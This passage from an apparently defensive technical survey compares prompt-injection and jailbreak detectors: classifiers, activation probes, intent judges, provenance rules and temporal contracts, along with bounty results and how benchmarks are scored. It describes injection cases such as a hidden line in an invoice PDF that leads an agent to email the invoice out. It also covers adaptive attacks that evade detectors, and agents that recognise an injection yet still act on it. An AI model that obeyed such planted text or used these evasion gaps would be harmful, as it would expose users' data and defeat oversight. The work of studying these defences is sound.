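In the researchers' tests on seven language tasks, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks. Known-answer detection with an untrained model flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks. DataSentinel also missed at most 6% of new attacks designed with knowledge of the detector but not its key, except when the application and the injection both involved judging whether a text was positive or negative. It missed 87% of those attacks. Such attacks only have to push the application's model towards a wrong answer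 on its existing task, so they may contain no new instruction for the detection model to follow.

DataSentinel also flags some harmless instructions. In the later benchmark by Jia and colleagues, which includes helpful instructions, it flagged between 0% and 48% of harmless tool outputs, depending on the subject area. Two researchers worked on both DataSentinel and the benchmark.

### Instructions that fit the task

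A writing assistant might call a grammar tool that returns "use active voice for clarity". This is an instruction, but it helps with what the user asked for. Jia and colleagues argue that many detectors wrongly flag such text because they look for any instruction. Their detector, AlignSentinel, sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task (the only class that counts as an attack), instructions that fit the task, and text without relevant instructions.

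AlignSentinel compares the text with the task using attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A model calculates many sets of attention weights in each layer. AlignSentinel pairs each token in the tool output with each token in the user's request and lists all the weights for each pair. A small neural network processes each list, averages the results and produces a probability for each class. The model's attention to the user's request tends to be weaker for text that conflicts with the task.

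On the researchers' own benchmark, which covers eight subject areas, the better of the detector's two versions made almost no errors separating attacks from harmless text. Training the detector on three classes worked better than training it on two. GPT-4o wrote the whole benchmark, so the training and test examples may share a style that real attackers don't use. On IHEval, an independent benchmark, the detector still made almost no errors on tool outputs. For conflicts between a user's message and the system prompt, it flagged 3% of harmless cases and missed 4% of attacks when it used the open model Qwen3-8B.

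AlignSentinel needs access to attention weights, which providers of closed models don't normally give customers, so a company that uses a closed model would have to run an open one alongside it. It's also unclear how the three classes apply to requests meant for Priya herself, such as a colleague's email asking for a report by Friday, so a team should include many such emails in its own tests.

Comparing text with the user's request can also help simpler detectors. Hashmi and colleagues added checks for emails that ask for an action the user didn't request. At their strict threshold, the F1 score on BIPIA rose from 0.183 to 0.733, although that version also left out one unreliable component.

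### Which open detectors are still maintained

Detectors need updates as attacks change, and two well-known open projects no longer get them. Arcjet's guide reports that LLM Guard, a set of scanners from Protect AI, was archived on 9 July 2026, along with its published models. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* dates the last release to May 2025. Rebuff, which combined rules, a model judge and a database of known attacks, closed in May 2025. Both can still be installed and will keep producing scores, so a team may not notice that development has stopped. A fork called LLM Guard Rails is actively maintained, according to its own description.

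As of September 2026, Arcjet lists three open projects as active:

- Sunglasses matches known attack patterns locally.
- Guardrails AI is a framework for running checks on inputs and outputs.
- NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia, lets developers program rules for conversations and tool use.

The last two are frameworks, so how well they detect attacks depends on which checks the developer turns on.

Prompt Guard 2 is still available, and Meta tells developers in its documentation to move to it from the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, which flagged 99% of NotInject. Many may not have done so, since the first version's Hugging Face page still showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026.

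## Detecting jailbreaks from the whole exchange and from the model's internal activity

Rules, encoders and judges usually score one piece of text at a time. This works for an email, but a jailbreak involves both a prompt and an answer, and each may look harmless without the other. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of judging the two together. Between January 2025 and January 2026, it developed a series of detectors that look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The later versions also use the guarded model's internal activity, which takes far less compute than running a second model on every exchange.

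### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules defining permitted and restricted content. Their rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote both permitted and restricted prompts and answers. The researchers expanded this set with translations, paraphrases and known kinds of jailbreak, then trained two classifiers on it. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain.

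One classifier scored the prompt. The other scored the answer while the model was writing it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as this score crossed a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a public product.

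An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, whereas the model's own safety training blocked 14%.

Those figures describe a different system from the one people had spent thousands of hours attacking. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

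### Judging the answer next to the prompt

Scoring prompts and answers separately missed some harmful answers, because they are recognisable as harmful only when read with the prompt. For example, "Heat it gently for ten minutes" could refer to soup or to a dangerous chemical, and a detector that receives only the answer can't distinguish the two.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone. As the guarded model writes, the classifier scores the answer in small batches of tokens, using the prompt and the earlier part of the answer as context. The software stores the classifier's work on the earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

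The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it without special training. The safeguards still needed about 50% more computation, because the old answer classifier was a smaller model.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

The next version was a cascade of two classifiers. The first scored every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the second, which was more accurate and about three times as large. Anthropic had built the second from Claude Haiku 4.5, its small commercial model.

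If the two stages use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per exchange, and a share f of traffic reaches the second, the average compute per exchange is c₁ + f·c₂. With c₁ = 0.33, c₂ = 1 and f = 0.1, the average is 0.43, so the cascade uses less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute.

A false alarm at the first stage only triggers another check, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low. A miss is more serious because the second classifier never receives the exchange. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets.

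This system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute by a factor of three, so adding the first stage cut it by only a further factor of about 1.8. Any larger reduction required a first stage that used less compute.

### Reading the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to predict the next token, and the software then normally discards them. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model has already calculated them, running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

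The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t, w contains the weights, and b is a constant. The second line converts the raw score z_t, called a logit, into a probability p_t that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88.

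For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, about 21,000 times as many.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simpler probes, which read one layer, performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the guarded model's computation. They tested the probes only on prompts, and no one had yet tried to attack the probes directly.

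### Why the probe averages over 16 tokens

A token can produce a high logit by chance, and a detector that stops an answer at the first high score would then interrupt a harmless one. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens in a harmless chemistry answer each have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6. That token alone gives a probability of 0.998, which would make the system stop the answer. Averaging all 16 logits gives (15 × −4 + 6) / 16, or about −3.4, which lowers the probability to 0.03. A passage in which all 16 tokens have a logit of 2 still gets a probability of 0.88.

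The averaging delays detection slightly. With a 16-token window, if an answer turns harmful and its logits jump from −4 to 2, the average becomes positive only at the eleventh harmful token. Cunningham and colleagues tried several window lengths, and those around 16 tokens worked best.

In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, so it stores one number rather than 16. It mixes each new logit into the old average with a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.1, the stray token in the example would move the average from −4 to −3, which is still far too low to trigger a flag.

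### Training on labels for whole exchanges

The training data has one label per exchange, but the probe gives a score at every token. A harmful answer may open with an ordinary paragraph, so if training treated every token in that exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe already considers most suspicious. The loss for an exchange with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is

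L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, p̄_t), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The probability p̄_t comes from the averaged logit, and the second sum runs over all scored positions s in the exchange. The weights w_t are separate from the probe's own weights w. A lower τ concentrates the loss on fewer positions, and the researchers set τ to 1.

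For example, if an exchange has three positions with averaged logits of −3, −3 and 3, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.06, because the probe gives the harmful part a high score and its low scores on the opening carry almost no weight. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.05, and training would push up the scores on the opening too.

If the same exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.03, compared with 1.05 under equal weights. The larger penalty suits a system in which one high score is enough to cut off an answer.

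The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to extract CBRN information, none of whom had contributed training data. Combining averaging and weighting let through fewer attacks than either alone. The best probe read every layer and let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier, but both had the same refusal rate on general conversations.

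The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Combining their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining two separate classifiers did.

### The production system, per million exchanges

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. The probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both logits:

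z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. The second stage can therefore outweigh a moderately high score from the probe, but the probe's score still affects the result.

Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, recording its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that means:

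- 945,000 went no further than the probe.
- 55,000 reached the second stage.
- 500 ended with a flag.

So the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. If the probe had blocked every exchange it flagged, it would have refused 55,000 requests per million.

The system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the cascade without a probe. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

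### What paid attackers found

Anthropic tested each of the four systems through a bounty programme in which participants tried to find one method that would make the guarded model answer eight CBRN questions. For each question, language models listed the main points in an unguarded model's answer, then checked how many appeared in the answer the participant obtained. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

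| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

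Four of the 13 attacks on the first system worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants found no such attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

Bounty hunters didn't find a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result for the final system therefore shows only that it resisted the people who signed up, for rewards of up to $35,000, and a better-equipped group might have more success.

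The counts are also too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is almost no evidence of which of the two systems is stronger. But attempts aren't really independent, since a participant may refine one idea over hundreds of prompts. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

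The reduction in computation is much better established. A team could reasonably conclude that the probe greatly reduced the computation the system needed without making it noticeably easier to break.

### What the 0.05% figure measures

The 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes real attacks as well as mistakes. Anthropic's public summary describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all production queries. If all 500 flags per million queries were mistakes, the false-positive rate was about 0.05%. If 100 of them were attacks, the false-positive rate was 0.04% and the precision was 20%. The flag rate is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate for that traffic. It doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

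The limit also applies only to general traffic. A service for chemistry students would send the system many more requests that resemble the ones it is meant to block. Sharma and colleagues had already found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

In its summary, Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusals measured with the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about 32%.

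Adding the probe didn't reduce refusals. The final system flagged 500 exchanges per million, while the cascade without a probe refused 360. The difference may not be due to the probe, because the two systems guarded different models and were measured in different periods. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, presents the cascade without a probe, with its 0.036% refusal rate, as the production system. An operator who cared more about avoiding refusals than saving computation might prefer that version.

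Anthropic built these systems, chose the questions and reported the results, though outside participants supplied the attacks. The researchers also thank the UK and US government AI institutes for testing various versions. None of the figures concern prompt injection, and a working CBRN detector should let the hidden line in Priya's email pass.

Finally, a good classifier needs reliable software around it. During the first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Teams should test the complete system, including whether a flag stops the text.

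### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into its public Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are harder to police because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that informed the deployment. The tests cover only prompts, and the paper doesn't report how the probes perform on live traffic.

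The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, which can hold several complete code repositories. As with long documents split into windows, averaging over the whole prompt hides a short attack, while taking the highest value of a running average causes more false alarms.

The probe the team selected also uses the highest value, but takes it from windows of ten tokens and learns which tokens in a window matter most. The table compares it with two simpler probes and with a language model used as a judge.

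| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of whole prompt | 1% | 11% | 0.5% | 99% | 70% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1% | 17% | 14% | 2% | 3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 14% | 0.7% | 6% | 9% |

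The researchers trained the selected probe only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for a million tokens take so much memory.

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's lets the probe both clear prompts with very low scores and flag those with very high ones. The rest go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone. Even a cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. The error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a team that weighs these errors differently might rank the detectors differently. The margins of error are also wide.

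Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. In Google's tests, however, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic introduced its own probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the probes flag possible misuse as the model responds, and Anthropic can block traffic it identifies as malicious. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes the company's warning that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

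### Probes for prompt injection

Activations can also reveal that a model has picked up a task from a document. *Get my drift?* (2024) introduced a probe that compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside text. An injected instruction makes the two differ, and the difference grows as the model reads more of it. On a private set of about 13,000 examples, the probe outperformed Meta's Prompt Guard without retraining. It beat a proprietary classifier, which had an AUC of 0.959, only after training on the same data.

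A high score from such a probe can mean that the text contains an injection or that the model is about to obey it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested how well five methods detect each. They gave 2,000 injections to each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and checked which ones the model followed. They calculated each method's AUC separately for failed and successful attacks, using the same 1,000 harmless inputs for comparison.

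| Method | What it measures | Qwen: failed attacks | Qwen: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs of an injection at the end of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving from the user's request to the outside text | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
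| Role probe | How closely outside text resembles a system message internally | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Exposure probe | Signs, just before the answer, that the model has met an injection | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong trace but is also easy for the model to reject. If so, a team that relied on PIShield would get many alerts about attacks that would fail anyway and miss more of the successful ones. Attention Tracker was better at detecting the attacks that succeeded. Detectors like it are better for deciding which answers to stop, while detectors like PIShield and J-lens are useful for finding out who is trying to attack.

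A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Dong and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, studied 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that didn't defend against it. The software around the model should therefore act on the probe's flag rather than leave the decision to the model.

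Even the best AUC in the table may not be enough for blocking. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means the detector catches only about half of successful attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The comparison also covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format. The two researchers had to adapt some of the methods, and both work for Operant AI, a security vendor.

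Probes can also learn accidental differences in their training data instead of signs of an attack. If the injected documents in a dataset are longer than the clean ones, a probe can score well by measuring length. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a study whose near-perfect results could reflect such differences. Test sets should therefore match harmless and injected documents for length, source and the position of the suspicious passage.

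Like AlignSentinel, all these methods require access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model normally have to rely on the text and a record of the agent's actions.

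## Detecting injection from what the agent does

An agent's actions are useful evidence of injection because most harmful injections need a tool call, such as one that sends a file or pays a bill. A detector can therefore rely less on how the hostile text is worded, and instead check whether each proposed call fits the user's request and trace where the values in the call came from.

### One invoice, three checks

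Suppose Priya asks her agent to summarise a PDF invoice from a printing company. Near the bottom is a request to confirm receipt by sending a copy to an address that appears nowhere else. After reading the PDF, the agent proposes to email the invoice to that address.

- A text detector that looks for overrides, such as Prompt Guard 2, would probably let the polite line through.
- An intent judge is a language model that compares the proposed action with the user's request. It would probably flag the email, because Priya asked only for a summary.
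- A provenance rule checks where a value came from. If recipients' addresses must come from Priya's request or the company's contact list, the rule blocks the email.

Now suppose Priya asks the agent to summarise the invoice and return a copy to the address it gives. The agent proposes the same call, but this time she wants it to go ahead. The judge allows it and the rule still blocks it. Both verdicts would be the same if an attacker had forged the invoice.

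| Check | Priya asked only for a summary | Priya asked for the email, and the invoice is genuine | Priya asked for the email, and the invoice is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Probably allows | Probably allows | Probably allows |
| Intent judge | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Provenance rule | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The judge fails when the user leaves an important choice to the document, and the rule fails when a legitimate value appears only in the document. Telling the genuine invoice from the forged one requires evidence from another source, such as the printer's address in the company's supplier records.

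### Models that judge intent

Meta's AlignmentCheck is an intent judge in LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards that also includes Prompt Guard 2. It runs after each step the agent takes (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). It receives the user's request, the earlier steps, and the latest action with the agent's stated reasoning, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict. It is prompted to flag only actions that are clearly unrelated to the request and to allow anything doubtful.

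In one recorded test, a user asked an agent to visit Dora's and Eve's websites and send each of them feedback. The judge allowed the call that opened Dora's site, then flagged one that opened a third site the user hadn't mentioned. The verdicts took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

AlignmentCheck doesn't pass tool outputs directly to the judge, to protect it from hostile text. The agent may still repeat that text in its reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues also recommend scanning the judge's input with Prompt Guard.

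Meta tested the judge on 600 scenarios of its own, half of them attacks. With Llama 4 Maverick, a large model, the judge caught over 83% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of harmless scenarios. Small models raised far more false alarms. Llama 3.2 1B correctly flagged one hijacked shopping agent, but its explanation wrongly cited the agent's search for the products the user wanted.

Meta also applied the safeguards to recorded runs by ten models on AgentDojo. This public benchmark has 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with attacks hidden in tool outputs.

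| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The drop from 47.7% to 43.1% means that AlignmentCheck flagged about one in ten of the harmless runs that had succeeded, a much higher rate than in Meta's own scenarios. The scoring counted an attack as stopped if the safeguard flagged the run at any point, even after the damage was done. Meta calls AlignmentCheck experimental and recommends full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions.

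OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar judge in the company's Guardrails library. The judge checks each tool call before it runs and each tool output afterwards. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also proposes to wire money, the judge should flag the transfer. It should also flag a weather report that includes the user's bank balance. Checking outputs may cause false alarms, because ordinary business tools often return fields that nobody requested.

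OpenAI tested the judge with several of its 2025 models on 1,000 synthetic agent runs, half of which contained an action or output that didn't fit the request.

| Judge model | AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% FPR | Median time | 95th-percentile time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.943 | 0% | 1.2 s | 2.5 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.993 | 98.6% | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 99.8% | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
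| gpt-5-nano | 0.999 | 99.6% | 5.9 s | 10.1 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9998 | 99.8% | 5.9 s | 9.0 s |
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |

The zero for gpt-4.1-nano is probably due to tied scores. OpenAI reports that this model can catch 80% of attacks with a precision of 98.2%, which implies seven or eight false alarms among the 500 harmless runs, or about 1.5%. If those false alarms share the top score, no threshold can bring the FPR down to 1% without missing every attack.

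OpenAI's test was probably too easy. In its published example, a user asks for a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. An attacker who wanted Priya's invoice would do better to request something that resembles her task. The default judge would also add about a minute of delay if it checked both the call and the output for each of her 20 emails, one after another.

An independent test of a different judge gave much worse results. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, gave an agent running the frontier model gpt-5.6-terra 43 attacks and 52 harmless tasks. Without a defence, only one attack succeeded, and the judge failed to prevent it. The judge also blocked 6% of legitimate calls. One attack is too few to establish a detection rate, but the 6% comes from a test with 367 verdicts and would be a serious problem for an agent that makes dozens of calls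 a day.

### Rules about where values come from

A provenance rule doesn't need to understand the hostile text, but it does need a reliable record of where each value came from. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, accept values from three sources: the user's request and account identity, an authenticated source that the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records. Their system works in four steps:

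1. Before deployment, the team lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the parameters an attacker could abuse, such as the recipient of a payment. Each parameter gets a default rule.
2. When a task arrives, a language model called the router reads the request and adjusts the rules to fit. It never reads tool outputs, so an injection can't influence it.
3. While the agent works, ordinary code labels incoming text by source. It relies on the platform's own metadata, such as a verified sender, and ignores any claim in the text itself.
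4. Before a listed tool runs, the code checks that each value whose rule restricts its source appears, whole, in an accepted source. Otherwise, it blocks the call.

The last step doesn't use a language model, so rewording an injection can't change the verdict on a given value, though it can still change which calls the agent attempts.

When Priya asks only for a summary, her request contains no recipient, so ROPE blocks the email. If she names the printer and tells the agent to use the address in the printer's email, the router can permit addresses from messages that the mail system has verified came from the printer. The PDF remains untrusted unless the platform can trace its contents to an authenticated author. An attacker who had taken over the printer's mailbox would pass the mail system's check.

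Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with simpler policies on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks involving code repositories, shopping and everyday errands. They used GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Accept any value the agent found | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Default rules, never adjusted | 25.0% | 0.0% |
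| Accept only values in the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |

Adjusting the rules to the request therefore let the agent complete many more tasks with almost no loss of security. But this result depended on a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8. With cheaper routers, the agent completed only 20% to 23% of harmless tasks, and 1.6% to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding the router to loosen any default stopped every attack in this test, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of harmless tasks.

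The researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrote each attack to get past the defence. Against DRIFT, an earlier system that judges actions against a plan, the rewriting raised attack success from 7.1% to 28.5% with one agent model. It had almost no effect on attack success against ROPE.

But ROPE blocks a lot of legitimate work. Across both benchmarks and all the agent models, 96 of 411 harmless runs failed after ROPE refused a call. In 83 of those runs, the required value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. One user asked an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

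The 51 attacks that got past ROPE show what a check on tool parameters can miss. In 23 of them, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer, which required no tool call. Another 21 put the harmful content in a message to an approved recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had let untrusted text alone determine a sensitive value.

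### Contracts for a sequence of actions

Some actions are acceptable only after others. A refund may need prior approval, so a check that considers each tool call alone can't enforce the policy. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which turns such policies into formal rules called contracts. One example contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks it before the tool runs, even after approval.

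The contracts use a logic with operators for time. A rule that requires confirmation before an agent sends anything looks like this:

(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "at every step". The agent either sends nothing until it has confirmation or never sends anything. Software updates the state of each rule after every action, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history. A language model can help write the contracts, but people review them before use, and the checks don't use a model.

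Xiao and colleagues wrote a provenance contract for AgentDojo. It blocks an action with outside effects if the action's target appeared in a tool output but not in the user's message, and isn't on a list of legitimate targets for the task. With GPT-4o as the agent, the contract cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. When there were no injections, the agent completed 71.8% of tasks with the contract and 72.6% without it, a difference of one task. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

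The small loss of completed tasks probably makes the method look better than it is. The researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real company would have no such solution for Priya's next request. They also replayed recorded runs, so the agent could not react to a block. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

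A version that learned its contracts from recorded attacks let only 0.79% succeed, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks, so the 11.1% figure is more useful. One of AgentDojo's own defences, which uses a language model to limit the available tools before the agent starts, let fewer attacks succeed (6.84%) and allowed the agent to complete just as many harmless tasks. That defence took about half a second, so ContrAgent's clearest advantage is speed.

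Of the attacks ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. The rest made the agent misuse legitimate values. Like ROPE, ContrAgent leaves the agent's answer and the content of permitted messages to other checks.

### How scoring can change the result

All these comparisons depend on what a benchmark counts as a successful attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that some vendors exist in a database, and an attacker uses hidden text to tell it to copy the vendors' bank details from the same database. An agent that ignores the hidden text still has to use the database tool. If the benchmark checks only the tool's name, it will count this correct behaviour as a successful attack.

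Shaw found this error while auditing an unnamed benchmark, then scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The first counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, and 56 attacks (21.7%) succeeded. The second also required the tool's arguments to match the attacker's aim, and three (1.2%) succeeded.

Another serious fault in the audited benchmark was that 39 of its 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The benchmark's reported attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 62.8%. With both faults corrected, no attacks succeeded, although the model read the attack text in 41 of the 43 cases.

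Counting tool names can also rank defences in the wrong order. A defence that removed the database tool would appear to stop every attack on it, even though the agent could no longer do its job. One that allowed the vendor check and blocked only the theft would appear to have failed. Published rankings that rely on tool names therefore need rescoring before anyone uses them to choose a product, and rescoring is possible only if the researchers kept the full calls.

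Shaw audited only one benchmark, so the 18-fold error may not apply to others. The corrected measures follow AgentDojo's, and the audit gives no specific reason to discount the AgentDojo results for AlignmentCheck or ContrAgent. A newer benchmark, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), also checks arguments. It scores the attack separately from the user's task, which matters because an agent can finish the summary and still send the invoice to a stranger.

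Comparisons can mislead even when the scoring is sound. In a table of GPT-4o results, Xiao and colleagues list attack success rates of 1.75% for LlamaFirewall and 11.1% for ContrAgent. But the 1.75% matches Meta's combined result across ten models, for which the undefended rate was 17.6%, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o. It would be fairer to use ContrAgent's result across 22 models, where attack success fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, although the two sets of models differ.

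The agent's age matters too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, while only one of Shaw's 43 attacks worked on gpt-5.6-terra with no defence in place. A test of this size can't show which defence is best on such a model. Fixed attacks also don't show how the model would fare against someone who kept adapting them.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

The checks so far need a user's request or a written rule. A behavioural baseline instead describes what an agent usually does, and the detector flags departures from it. For example, an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it may be following instructions from an attacker who wants to hide the evidence.

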